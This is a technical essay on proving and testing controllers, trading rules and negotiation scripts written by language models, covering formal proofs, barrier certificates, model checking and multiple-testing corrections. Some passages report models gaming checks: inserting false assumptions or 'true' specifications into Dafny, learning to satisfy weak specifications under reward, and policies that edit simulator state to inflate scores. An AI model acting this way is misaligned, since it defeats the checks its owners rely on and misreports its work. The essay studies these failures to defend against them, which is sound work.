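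Four controllers from the same search did much better together. By simulating all four on each job and keeping the best result, the system finished 41 jobs and raised the average to 58.7. Four controllers from the restart schedule finished all 42. The simulation reveals a stall before the real job starts, but an owner who relies on it has to approve the simulator, all four controllers and the rule for choosing among them.

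### When the solver proves something about a different program

An early version of the audit "proved" for 63 controllers, including the best one, that a thicker slab never gets a smaller reduction, although the best controller breaks this rule. The translator had skipped an assignment it couldn't translate and kept the variable's earlier value of 0. Z3's proof was correct, but only for a reduction that is always 0. The same fault produced refutations for 45 other controllers.

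The repaired translator treats a variable as unknown whenever it can't follow every path that sets the variable. It leaves any requirement that depends on such a variable to testing, and none of the 63 proofs remained after the repair.

False proofs are harder to notice than false counterexamples. An engineer can expose a false counterexample by running the program on it and seeing nothing go wrong, but a false proof supplies no input to try. One remedy is to run the translated formula and the original program on the same few hundred inputs and compare the results. Here the formula would have returned 0 where the program returned 2.0 millimetres.

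### From the program to the machine it controls

The stall arose in the loop between the controller and the mill, so a proof about a single command can rule it out only if somebody thinks of the right requirement. A proof about the whole loop has to include a model of the plant as well as the program.

Such proofs usually rest on an inductive invariant, a statement about the state of the system that meets three conditions:

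- It is true at the start.
- If it is true before a step, it is true after the step.
- It is false in every bad state.

The first two conditions keep the statement true after one step, then after two, and so on forever, and the third means that the system never reaches a bad state.

If each pass removes exactly what the five-line controller commands, "the slab is at least as thick as its target" is an inductive invariant, because the slab starts above the target and the controller never removes more than the remaining excess. At most 105 millimetres have to come off, and every pass before the last removes at least 16, so under the same assumption the job takes at most seven passes.

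Suppose the real mill removes 1 per cent more than the controller commands. A final pass of 20 millimetres then removes 20.2 and ruins the slab. The solver's proof about the program is still correct, but the plant model was wrong. The owner could instead assume that the mill removes between 99 and 101 per cent of each command, and have the controller divide its last command by 1.01. The slab would never be too thin, but after a 20-millimetre pass it could be 0.4 millimetres too thick.

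A requirement often isn't an invariant by itself. A trolley 1 metre from a wall and moving at 10 metres per second hasn't hit the wall, but it will. The proof needs a stronger statement, for example that the square of the speed never exceeds twice the braking deceleration times the distance to the wall. If the brakes slow the trolley by 5 metres per second every second, a trolley moving at 10 metres per second must be at least 10 metres from the wall. Finding the stronger statement is usually the hard part, and a language model is well suited to guessing it because the check rejects wrong guesses.

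#### Barrier certificates

For systems that change continuously, engineers use a similar tool called a barrier certificate. It is a formula *B* that assigns a number to every state and meets these conditions:

- *B* is zero or more in every starting state.
- *B* is negative in every unsafe state.
- Wherever *B* is exactly zero, the policy makes it increase.

To get from a starting state to an unsafe one, *B* would have to fall through zero, and the last condition prevents that.

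*LLM2Cert* works through an example in which a language model wrote both the policy and the barrier. The state consists of two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, which change at the rates

*x*₁′ = *x*₂ + *u*₁

*x*₂′ = −0.3*x*₁ − 0.2(1 + cos *x*₁)*x*₂ − 0.1*x*₁³ + *u*₂

where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the policy's commands. The system starts within 0.6 of the point (0, 0) and must never come within 1 of the point (2, 2). The model proposed

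*u*₁ = −*x*₁/(1 + *x*₁²), *u*₂ = −*x*₂/(1 + *x*₂²), *B* = 1 − *x*₁² − *x*₂²

*B* is zero on a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). All the starting states lie inside this circle and all the unsafe ones outside it. On the circle, the two commands raise *B* at a rate of at least 1. The cosine term can't reduce that rate, and the other terms can reduce it by at most 0.7. *B* therefore increases at a rate of at least 0.3 there, so the system can't leave the circle.

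Solvers proved that the first two conditions hold and that the commands stay within their limits. The condition on the circle contains a cosine, which two of the four solvers couldn't handle. A third could handle it only if *x*₁ and *x*₂ had fixed limits, which they don't here, and the fourth ran out of time. The model then wrote a proof in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step of a mathematical argument, and its third attempt passed.

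The figure of 0.3 also determines how wrong the plant model can be before the proof fails. On the circle, an extra push of size *d* that the equations leave out can lower the rate by at most 2*d*, so the proof still holds for any push smaller than 0.15. An owner should ask for this margin along with the proof and compare it with measurements of the real machine.

On a benchmark of 105 systems, *LLM2Cert* found and proved certificates for 81, compared with 63 when the model made one proposal without feedback. The other 24 systems may still be safe, since failing to find a certificate doesn't show that a system is unsafe. Five other methods together certified 19 of the 51 systems they could handle, but they used their own, looser conditions, and only 11 of those certificates passed when the researchers required the exact conditions. An owner who receives a certificate should therefore check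 which conditions it met.

### When the environment is random

Some requirements can't be guaranteed. For example, a robot on ice may slip whatever it does. Probabilistic model checking computes the probability that a policy meets such a requirement. Someone first writes a model that lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability of each next state. Once a policy fixes the action for every state, the next state depends only on these probabilities.

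Suppose a robot next to its goal reaches it with probability 0.6, falls into a hole with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays where it is. Its probability *p* of ever reaching the goal satisfies

*p* = 0.6 + 0.3*p*

which gives about 0.857. A model checker sets up an equation like this for every state the policy can reach and solves them all together. Simulation can only estimate the answer, and may miss rare failures.

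Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, used this method on neural networks whose weights a language model had written without training. The language model received a description of the environment, the requirement and the shape of the network, and returned every weight as a number. It also listed some states with the action the network was meant to take in each, so that a quick test could catch mistakes in the weights. The model checker Storm then computed the probability that the network met the requirement. If the probability was too low, the language model received the result and edited the weights.

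Gross tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro on a slippery grid, a taxi that must refuel between jobs and a simplified stock market. In all 18 runs, the first network already reached the highest probability that any policy could achieve. On the slippery grid, that maximum was only 0.822, because even the best policy sometimes ends in a hole.

A harder requirement was that the taxi must complete two jobs and, until then, never carry a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel. In one run, the first network met this requirement with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9 per cent of states. The language model then edited the weights to match a list of optimal actions. That share rose to 98.4 per cent, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. A single wrong action can make the taxi fail every time if it comes in a state that the taxi always passes through,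 and wrong actions in states it never reaches have no effect. After one round of feedback from Storm, the language model restored the probability to 1.

These probabilities depend on the environment model, just as barrier certificates depend on the plant model. In the simplified market, prices move one unit at a time with fixed probabilities, and a trader starts with 5 units of capital. Storm calculated that the written policies reach 50 units with probability 1. This is correct in the model, but nobody should expect it in a real market. Small changes to the task can also change these probabilities. Of six networks written for a taxi with two jobs, four also completed a third job with probability 1, and the other two with probability 0.

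The environments had at most 16,496 states. Each extra input multiplies the number of states, so an owner with a more complicated machine has to simplify the model and justify the simplification.

### Models that write the proof as well

Many useful programs contain loops or data structures that a solver can't analyse without help. Languages such as Dafny, Verus and Lean let the author write a specification and the steps of a proof beside the code. For a loop that adds up the numbers from 1 to *n*, the author might add the invariant that the total after *i* rounds is *i*(*i* + 1)/2, and the computer checks the rest of the proof.

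In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked for both a program and a proof that it meets the specification, a task they call vericoding. Nine models together solved 82 per cent of the Dafny tasks, 44 per cent of the Verus tasks and 27 per cent of the Lean tasks, counting a task as solved if any model succeeded. The best single model for each language solved 67.5, 30.9 and 17.9 per cent respectively. Dafny and Verus pass much of the routine reasoning to a solver, while a Lean author has to write out more of it.

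*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test by translating 250 competition problems into Dafny. GPT-5.5 solved 11.6 per cent in a single attempt, and a system that retried using Dafny's error messages solved 56.4 per cent. Dafny accepted 127 programs for the easy and medium problems as correct, but only 38 passed the competition's own tests. The other 89 ran out of time or memory, partly because of the conversion from Dafny to Python. The specifications had set no limit on either. The specification for a controller that must answer before the next pass should include a time limit.

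Whole projects are harder still, because a change in one file can break proofs in another. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 code repositories in Lean. With 90 minutes per repository, the best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87.3 per cent of the individual requirements but completed only 27 repositories. In five cases, agents replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler, slower one that met the same requirements, and proved all 250 of them. The same agents had proved only 201 when they had to keep the original algorithms.

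More capable models have appeared since these tests and would probably score higher. A typical policy is also closer in size to a single function than to a repository. The effort of writing proofs is therefore becoming a weaker excuse for deploying a short controller without them, and more of the difficulty lies in choosing what to prove.

### Proofs of weak requirements

A verifier can accept a program while proving almost nothing about it. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier vericoding system with Claude Opus 4.7 and ran it ten times on each of 164 small Python tasks. The Dafny verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs, but 94.7 per cent of those contained no condition on the program's result. Dafny had checked some things about them, such as that they finish, but not that their answers were right. Only 1.9 per cent of the accepted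 programs referred to a condition defined in a separate specification, though that figure alone would exaggerate the problem, because an author can also write a good condition directly into the program.

A specification can also include a condition that is too weak. Vempaty and colleagues describe a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result is at least 0, a program that always returns 0 has a valid proof, even though the correct result for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7. In their own system, every accepted program had to refer to a separate specification, yet 11.5 per cent of the programs on one benchmark and 14.8 per cent on another failed hidden tests.

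Training against a checker can teach a model to exploit such gaps. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) rewarded a model whenever Dafny accepted its program. The acceptance rate rose from 2.2 to 58.1 per cent, partly because the model had learned to satisfy weak specifications without solving the intended problem. After Tan removed the tasks with weak specifications and let the model revise its answers, training raised the rate from 9.7 to only 31.1 per cent.

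A specification that a model writes after reading the code can also copy the code's faults. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models faulty programs and had them write the specifications. When a faulty program passed, the specification had usually copied the fault. For GPT-5.5, this explained 82 per cent of such cases, and in the rest the specification was too weak. This is another reason to settle the specification before the search starts, using only the request.

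A specification can also exclude valid inputs by assuming too much about them, and *VerusEval* (2026) lists this among the faults that a verifier won't detect. In the extreme case, the assumptions contradict each other. If somebody mistypes the range for the five-line controller so that the thickness must be both above 110 and below 5, the solver will report that no input breaks the requirement, because no input satisfies the assumptions. A quick safeguard is to leave out the requirement and have the solver find one input that satisfies the assumptions.

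Ye and colleagues apply the same idea to requirements. Their agents may submit a proof that no program could satisfy a requirement, or that several requirements conflict, and these proofs exposed errors that human reviewers had missed. Such proofs can't reveal a requirement that is satisfiable but too weak. Finding one takes a different check, such as trying a deliberately bad controller that commands a 0.5-millimetre pass with 3.4 millimetres left.

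### Proofs that let the owner ignore the author

Finding a proof can take hours of search, but checking one is usually quick and mechanical. In the 1990s, George Necula and Peter Lee used this difference in a method called proof-carrying code. The recipient of a program publishes a safety rule, and the author sends the program with a proof that the program obeys the rule. The recipient's own software works out from the program what the proof has to establish, then checks the proof.

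The recipient doesn't need to know who wrote the program or why. If someone tampers with the program in transit, either the check fails because the proof no longer fits, or the altered program still obeys the rule. This suits policies written by a model whose competence or honesty the owner doubts, since a proof passes the check if and only if it is valid, whoever wrote it.

However, the author must not be able to change the rule or the checker. Bursuc and colleagues caught models inserting a command that makes Dafny assume a falsehood, from which anything can be proved, and replacing the required condition with "true". They also prepared for models opening a comment in one block of code and closing it in another, which would make Dafny ignore the specification in between, though no model tried this.

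The defences are simple. *LLM2Cert* keeps the statement fixed and lets the model write only the proof, then rejects any proof that contains a placeholder or adds an assumption. Ye and colleagues copy the agent's work into a fresh version of the project before checking it, so the agent's edits anywhere else have no effect. An owner can do the same by keeping the specification, input ranges and plant model in files that the author model can't write to.

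The owner still has to trust those files, the checker and the software that translates the program into logic. The steel study's false proofs arose in that translation. If engineers convert the program to another language before deploying it, the owner also has to trust the converter. The check has to run again after every edit. When it takes a fraction of a second, the deployment system can run it automatically and refuse any version that fails.

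A hostile author can still do harm in ways the requirements don't rule out. For example, it could supply a correct proof that a steel mill controller never rolls a slab too thin, but write the controller so that it stalls on every order for 7-millimetre plate.

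## Testing the policy and counting the candidates that were tried

A single simulated order for 7-millimetre plate would reveal that the controller stalls, even if its proof is sound. But owners also use test scores to choose among what may be hundreds of candidates, and the best score is partly due to luck.

Finance researchers have done the most detailed work on correcting for the number of candidates tried, because past prices are a noisy test and anyone can run thousands of backtests on them.

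### How high a score luck can produce

The usual score for a trading rule is its Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by the standard deviation of the returns, stated per year. A rule with no skill has a true ratio of zero, but its measured ratio over four years is typically within about 0.5 of zero. If an author model writes 100 unrelated rules with no skill, the best of them will have a measured ratio of about 1.27 on average, which makes it look like a good rule.

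Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a correction for this. It starts with a bar, the best score that luck alone would be expected to produce:

bar = *σ* × [(1 − *γ*) · *z*(1 − 1/*N*) + *γ* · *z*(1 − 1/(*eN*))]

- *N* is the trial count.
- *σ* is the spread of the candidates' Sharpe ratios, measured as their standard deviation.
- *z*(*p*) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability *p*. For example, *z*(0.99) is 2.33.
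- *γ* is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.577, and *e* is about 2.718.

With 100 trials, the two *z* values are 2.33 and 2.68, and the bracketed term is 2.53. If the spread is 0.5, the bar is 1.27. With the same spread, the bar would be about 0.79 after 10 trials, 1.93 after 10,000, and 2.08 for the best of the 35,190 programs in AlphaForgeBench.

The formula is undefined for a single trial, because *z*(0) is minus infinity. In that case nobody has selected among candidates, so the bar is the benchmark the rule has to beat, usually zero. An owner who writes down one rule in advance and tests only that rule therefore needs much less evidence than an owner who searches among candidates.

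The spread matters as much as the count, and short tests widen the spread. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) recorded 545 trials in its ledger, but its test lasted only 139 days. The bar was 0.26 per day, or about 4.1 per year, and no strategy came near it.

Beating the bar isn't enough, because the bar is an average. The best of many unskilled rules will beat it in roughly four searches out of ten. The Deflated Sharpe Ratio therefore takes into account how far the winner is above the bar and how long the test was:

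DSR = Φ[(*S* − bar) · √(*T* − 1) / √(1 − *g* · *S* + (*k* − 1) · *S*²/4)]

*S* is the winner's Sharpe ratio, *T* is the number of returns in the test, and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. The skewness *g* measures how lopsided the returns are, and the kurtosis *k* measures how often they are extreme. *S* and the bar must be per period, such as per day, not per year. The result is the probability that a rule whose true Sharpe ratio equals the bar would have scored lower than the winner did. Researchers usually want at least 0.95.

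### Whether the winner keeps its place

The probability of backtest overfitting measures something different, which is how well the search's way of choosing a winner holds up on data it didn't use. A common version of the calculation goes as follows:

1. Cut the test period into 16 equal blocks.
2. Pick eight of the blocks and find the candidate that scored best on them.
3. Rank that candidate against all the others on the remaining eight blocks.
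4. Repeat this for all 12,870 ways of picking eight blocks from 16.

The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of these splits in which the winner ranked no higher than the median on the other half. If none of the candidates has skill, it should be around 0.5. A value near 0 means winners usually rank above the median on the other half too, and a value well above 0.5 means whatever made a candidate win on one half tends to hurt it on the other.

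Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* that this measures rank, not profit. The winner can stay ahead of the other candidates even when every candidate, including the winner, loses money.

### An agent's best rule out of 102

In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gençay (2026) applied both measures to a search in which GPT-4.1 designed the trading rules. Rather than writing free-form code, the model built each rule by calling tools that add a feature (such as the price change over the past year), combine features, or set how the portfolio responds to them. The rules traded shares in 453 large US companies and paid commissions, spreads, the cost of moving the price and the cost of borrowing shares. The search used only the design window, 2017 to 2021, and Gençay held back 2022 to 2025 for a final test.

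The model made 100 proposals, of which 99 were valid. Including a few reference rules, the ledger contained 102 trials. The best rule bet against recent price moves, with trading volume as a second signal, and had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 in the design window. Holding all the shares in equal amounts would have had a ratio of 1.15.

The bar after 102 trials was a Sharpe ratio of 1.21, which implies a spread of about 0.48 between the candidates. The winning rule's Sharpe ratio over five years was also 0.48 above the bar. With yearly figures, and leaving out the small correction for the shape of the returns, its Deflated Sharpe Ratio is Φ(0.48 × √5) = Φ(1.07), or 0.86. The rule therefore failed certification, since it would have needed a Sharpe ratio of about 1.95 to reach 0.95.

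On the held-out years its Sharpe ratio was 0.18. It gained 4.7 per cent in four years, while holding all the shares gained 40.8 per cent.

| Rule | Sharpe ratio in design years | Sharpe ratio in held-out years | Deflated Sharpe Ratio | Probability of backtest overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1's best, US shares | 1.69 | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 5's best, US shares | 0.44 | −0.33 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
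| An agent's best, 39 funds | 0.37 | −0.23 | not given | 0.80 |

The first row shows why an owner needs more than one measure. The probability of backtest overfitting was only 0.01, because most of the candidates lost money and the winner stayed ahead of them even as its own advantage disappeared. In the search over 39 funds, the same measure gave a correct warning before anyone looked at the held-out years.

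Gençay also repeated a shorter search of 18 trials five times. All five winners made money in the held-out years, with Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70, but their Deflated Sharpe Ratios were only 0.15 to 0.29. Holding the shares gave a Sharpe ratio of 0.60 in those years, so the profits are weak evidence of skill. A randomly weighted portfolio of the 39 funds gained 23 per cent over nine held-out years.

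The tests don't reject everything. Over those nine years, an index fund and an equal holding of all 39 funds both had Sharpe ratios whose 95 per cent confidence intervals excluded zero, but no rule designed by a model did.

The study is limited to two models and to rules based only on price and volume. The share list contains mostly companies that still existed at the end, which inflates the rules' results and so makes their failure more convincing. The Deflated Sharpe Ratio treats the trials as comparable draws, although many candidates were variations on one idea. Gençay never planted a rule with a modest but real advantage, so nobody knows how often these tests would reject a good rule.

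Qian, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Quant-Arena*, got similar results with models that wrote their rules as Python programs. Each model could test up to five candidates on Chinese share prices from 2022 and 2023, then had to freeze one program, which the benchmark ran on prices from 2024. Of 38 combinations of model and reasoning effort, one beat the market, returning 18.4 per cent against 17.1. Because this was the best of 38 results, the small margin may also be luck. On a scale of 0 to 100, the revised programs scored 10.4 points higher than programs written without feedback on 2022 and 2023, but only 5.7 points higher on 2024, so part of what the models had learned from feedback applied only to the years they had tested on.

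### A rule that saw the future

Both statistical measures assume that the backtests used only information available at the time. To see what happens when that is false, Gençay planted a rule that used the next day's return as an input. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 in the design years and 51.5 in the held-out years, and its Deflated Sharpe Ratio was 1.00. Testing on held-out data didn't expose the leak, because the rule used the next day's return in those years too.

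The agent could not have built the planted rule, because its tools offered no feature that used future data, and a rule could shift data only backwards in time. The planted rule passed every statistical test in this study, so only the restricted set of building blocks excluded it.

A Sharpe ratio of 35 is obviously suspicious, but most leaks of future information are harder to notice. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested a simple rule that bought shares after good headlines and bet against them after bad ones. The rule earned 0.32 per cent per trade when headlines were matched to prices by calendar date. But 178 of the headlines had come out after the market closed, so the rule was trading on them before they were published. With the correct publication times, it lost 0.07 per cent per trade.

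The owner of a written policy can catch such leaks by changing the prices after a cutoff day and checking whether the signals up to that day change. Wang built a check of this type for agents that call a model at every decision, and tested it on 48 planted leaks. It caught all of them when the cutoff was a day on which the agent made a decision. With cutoffs at fixed points in the period, it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 data. A written policy runs quickly enough for its owner to try every day as the cutoff.

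This check can't detect what the author model learned about past prices in training. Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna no data and asked how particular shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. It got the direction right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for always guessing the more common direction. A model that has learned this can write a rule that suits 2022 even if the program never reads a future price. The final test should therefore use data from after the author model's training cutoff.

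### Keeping the ledger

The correction is only as accurate as the trial count, which the person reporting a result often can't reconstruct afterwards. Gençay's system sends every candidate through a single evaluation function that records each trial in the ledger, so neither the model nor the researcher can leave one out.

What counts as a trial depends on what somebody could have selected. Xu and colleagues give the example of four prompts and three memory settings, which make 12 configurations. Running each one five times produces 60 results. The count is 12 if the researcher picks the configuration with the best average, and 60 if the researcher picks the best single run. The ledger should also include failed candidates, revisions made after seeing results, and the decision to stop.

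Held-out data becomes a weaker test if an owner tries a candidate on it, dislikes the result and asks for another, because the data is then part of the search. *Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system that allows the final data to be used only once. The system writes a permanent receipt before opening the data, and a crash after that still counts as the one use. Each entry in the system's ledger contains a fingerprint of the previous entry, so any later edit is detectable.

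In one of Zhang's searches, a language model wrote a rule for selling options on a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100. The rule had a Sharpe ratio of 2.94 in the first test period, 3.34 in the second, and 0.26 on the final data. It still made a small profit there and passed eight of the nine final checks, but Zhang rejected it, having decided in advance that a rule must pass all nine.

#### A search can lower its own bar

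If the author model can see the current bar and keep searching until a candidate passes, it can lower the bar by adding mediocre candidates. Suppose a search has made 30 trials and their scores have a spread of 0.5, so the bar is 1.04. Thirty more candidates that all score exactly the average would reduce the spread to 0.35. The higher trial count raises the bar slightly, but the smaller spread lowers it more, to 0.82. A winner with a score of 0.9 would now pass without any new evidence about it.

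Gençay (2026) proves in *Can a search hold its own bar?* that an average candidate nearly always has this effect, and suggests two defences. The first is to set a minimum for the spread before the search starts, and the second is never to let the bar fall. When Gençay inserted 30 near-average candidates into recorded searches, the unprotected bar fell by a median of 0.18. The minimum spread reduced the fall to 0.05, and the second defence prevented it.

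Of the 37 searches with these corrections built in, 36 ended by reporting that nothing had passed. All 16 searches without the corrections reported a winner. None of the rules selected in either group had a Sharpe ratio clearly above zero on held-out data.

The candidates also varied much less than their number suggests. In searches of about 100 trials, the returns amounted to only six to eight independent patterns. Using the full count therefore makes the threshold too strict, but Gençay advises against replacing it during the search with an estimate of the number of independent trials, because near-copies would lower that estimate too.

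### How long a trading rule takes to confirm

Even a perfect ledger can't make up for a short test. The usual measure of how clearly a result differs from zero, the *t*-statistic, grows with the square root of time:

*t* ≈ Sharpe ratio × √years

Researchers commonly want *t* to be about 2. A rule with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs (2/0.6)² ≈ 11 years of held-out data to have about an even chance of reaching that, because the measured ratio is as likely to be below the true one as above it. For an 80 per cent chance, it needs about 22 years. A one-year test can confirm only a ratio of about 2 or more.

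Published tests of trading systems based on language models are usually short. Zhang (2026), in *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, examined 91 papers, of which 75 contained a trading test. The median test lasted 12 months, and 51 per cent of the tests deducted no trading costs. Only 9 per cent corrected their results for the number of strategies tried. Another 23 papers reported a count, but in 13 of them the count was of repeated runs of one strategy with different random seeds. Repeated runs show how much a result varies by chance, not how many strategies the researchers rejected.

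Xu and colleagues reviewed 18 studies and found none that applied this type of correction. The survey *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) shows somewhat better reporting of other basics. Of 80 studies, 50 reported a split between earlier and later data, 47 reported trading costs and 48 said how they had handled companies that disappeared. But only one of the 19 studies from the first round of collection reported trading costs, compared with 46 of the 61 added later. The two rounds used different search methods and depths of checking, so this may not be a real improvement.

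The reviews have weaknesses. Zhang sells research tools in this area and had language models classify the papers, although he has published the classifications with supporting quotes. Xu and colleagues chose their 18 studies by judgement. Many of the systems reviewed also call a model at each decision instead of running a finished program. Still, an owner who receives a trading rule with a good backtest but no ledger should assume that nobody has corrected the backtest for the number of candidates tried.

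A strategy's measured performance may also depend on the backtesting software. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) warns that one strategy can pass every correction for multiple trials and still have materially different Sharpe ratios in different backtest programs. Running the winning strategy in a second program is an easy precaution.

### What a run without failures shows

For a machine controller, the question is usually how often it fails. Suppose a policy passes *n* independent test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives

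*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a policy runs n times without failing, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 300 clean runs, the owner can be fairly confident that the policy fails less than 1 per cent of the time. To lower the bound to one failure in a million runs, the owner would need about 3 million clean runs. The 200 randomly chosen inputs in the steel audit could at best put the failure rate below 1.5 per cent, so the audit could easily miss a fault that affects only a few inputs.

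The bound holds only if the test runs are independent. Running a fixed program 300 times on the same slab amounts to one test, and running it on 300 slabs from the same hot afternoon may not provide much more evidence. The bound also applies only to conditions like those tested, so clean runs under the conditions of the search, however many, could not have ruled out the steel controller's stalls on unfamiliar jobs.

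If a test run fails and somebody repairs the policy, the count has to start again, because the earlier runs tested a different policy. If the owner accepts one failure instead, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/*n*.

Picking the best of many candidates invalidates this bound, just as it inflates a Sharpe ratio. Suppose an author model writes 100 unrelated controllers that each fail 4 per cent of the time, and the owner tests each one 100 times. Each controller has only a 1.7 per cent chance of passing all its tests, but the chance that at least one of the 100 does so is 82 per cent. The owner would pick that one and wrongly conclude that it fails less than 3 per cent of the time.

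The simplest remedy is to test the chosen controller again on new runs. If that is impractical, the owner can replace the 3 in the formula with the natural logarithm of 20 times the number of candidates. For 100 candidates this is 7.6, so 100 runs without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 7.6 per cent.

### Policies that change the test

All of these calculations assume that the score came from the policy's actions, but a policy that can alter the simulator can produce any score.

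Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, had language models write policies for two simple games. In one, ten players collect apples, which grow back only if somebody cleans a polluted river. Each policy was a Python function that received the game's live state as an object in memory and returned a move. Before running a policy, the system checked that its code didn't open files, use the network or execute text as code, but it didn't prevent the policy from changing the game's state directly.

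In a separate experiment, Gallego asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find ways to cheat. The model wrote five policies that altered the game's state instead of playing by its rules, for example by making apples appear or removing the pollution. All five passed the code check and a short trial run. Against simple opponents, the player's reward rose from its normal level of 17 to as much as 1,000.

More measures would not necessarily have exposed the cheating. Gallego also tracked how efficiently the whole group collected apples and how long the supply lasted. The policy that created apples was the most efficient in the study, because the extra apples benefited everyone. The same policy would be useless on a real machine, where there is no simulator to edit.

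Gallego found no cheating in the ordinary runs, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were asked only to maximise reward. This is mildly reassuring, but there were only 24 such searches with repeated revision. Even if they count as independent, the upper bound on the share that would cheat is about 12 per cent. Longer searches optimise the score harder and might produce cheating more often.

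The simulator should run in a separate process from the policy, send it a copy of only the observations it is allowed to see, and accept only an action in return. If the two must share memory, the policy should have read-only access, and the system can compare hashes of the game's state before and after each call to the policy to detect any changes.

An owner can also detect this kind of tampering afterwards by recording the policy's actions and replaying them in a fresh simulator from the same starting state and random seed, without running the policy. The replay will reproduce the score if it came from the actions, but if the policy had been creating apples, the replay would contain only the moves and the score would drop.

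## Testing scripts that face other parties: negotiation and pricing

A buyer who negotiates with the same script every week can learn how it behaves and change tactics. The script's owner therefore has to test it against opponents who are trying to exploit it.

### How a buyer learns the lowest price

Suppose a supplier uses a script to sell a machine part. The script starts at £1,000, lowers the price by £50 each time the buyer refuses, and never goes below £700. That floor is the supplier's reservation price, the lowest it would accept rather than keep the part. The part is worth £900 to the buyer.

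The owner tests the script on simulated buyers who open at £600 and raise their offer by £50 each round. The two sides meet at £800, which is £100 above the reservation price.

A real buyer who refuses every offer sees prices of £1,000, £950 and £900, and can already guess the pattern. The seventh and eighth offers are both £700, which reveals the floor. In every later session, the buyer refuses six offers and accepts the seventh. Over 200 sales, the supplier earns £20,000 less than the tests predicted, although the script follows its specification every time.

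The script could instead lower its price by only as much as the buyer has just raised the offer. Researchers have studied concession rules like this since the 1990s (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026, *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*). A buyer who never raises the offer then gets no discount. But a buyer who opens at £400 instead of £600 will reach a deal with the script at £700, so a lower opening offer causes the same loss.

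Ending the talks at random after a refusal makes waiting riskier, but it also loses sales. If each refusal had a 30 per cent chance of ending the session, this buyer would still do best to hold out for £750, and only 17 per cent of sessions would reach that price.

A fixed price of £850 would protect the supplier from exploitation by this buyer, who could do no better than pay it. But the supplier would lose every buyer who values the part at less than £850.

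### Measuring exploitability

Exploitability is how much an opponent can gain by tailoring its behaviour to a known policy. An owner can calculate it as

exploitability = opponent's result with a best response − opponent's result in ordinary play

where a best response is whatever behaviour earns the opponent the most against that policy. For the first script, this is (900 − 700) − (900 − 800), or £100 per sale. In games where one side's gain is the other's loss, game theorists usually take as the baseline the result when both sides play as well as possible. An owner should state which baseline the figure uses, because generous test buyers make a script look more exploitable.

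The owner can estimate exploitability by searching for a best response:

1. Freeze the script, including its numbers.
2. Create many opponents with different tactics, have each maximise its own result, and let them revise their tactics between sessions.
3. Take the most successful opponent and run it again on new sessions, because the best of many noisy scores is partly luck.
4. Run the search twice, once with opponents that see only the script's offers and once with opponents that can read its code. The difference shows how much secrecy is worth.

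The result is a lower bound, since a better opponent may exist. The owner can find the exact figure only if the opponent has a limited set of options. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) studies sellers who build pricing rules by choosing settings on a dashboard. The dashboard allows 67,068 distinct rules, and the researchers computed the profit for every pair of them, which gives the best response to any rule.

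Nobody can list every possible program, so for free-form code a language model has to do the search. Lin and colleagues had a model write a program that responds to an opponent's source code, then improve it using the game's results and unit tests. They tested this on games in which both sides benefit from coordinating, so their results are weaker evidence of how well a model would find an attack. The attacking programs should run in a separate process from the game, because they might otherwise win by editing its state, as Gallego's cheating policies did.

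An owner can sometimes choose a setting in which knowing the script helps rival bidders less. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, each bidder's best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to them. Albayaydh and Zhao tested two live models in such auctions. One bid its exact valuation in all 30 trials, and the other did so in 3.3 per cent of its trials. A script can guarantee truthful bidding with one line of code. However, a dishonest auctioneer who has read the script could insert a fake bid just below the script's own.

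### Programs that read each other

Game theorists have studied what happens when both sides can read each other's code. Their usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With commonly used payoffs, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two rational players both defect and get 1 each.

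In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code and then chooses the move. Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium in 2004 as a set of programs where no player can do better by replacing only their own. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, describe his simplest cooperating program, now called CliqueBot:

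```
def play(my_code, their_code):
    if their_code == my_code:
        return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
```

Two copies of the program cooperate and get 3 each. If one player switches to any other program, the other player's copy defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so the pair is an equilibrium.

CliqueBot is fragile because it compares text instead of behaviour. If one owner renames a variable or adds a space, both programs defect. Two owners who commission scripts separately would almost never get identical text.

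#### Cooperation by proof

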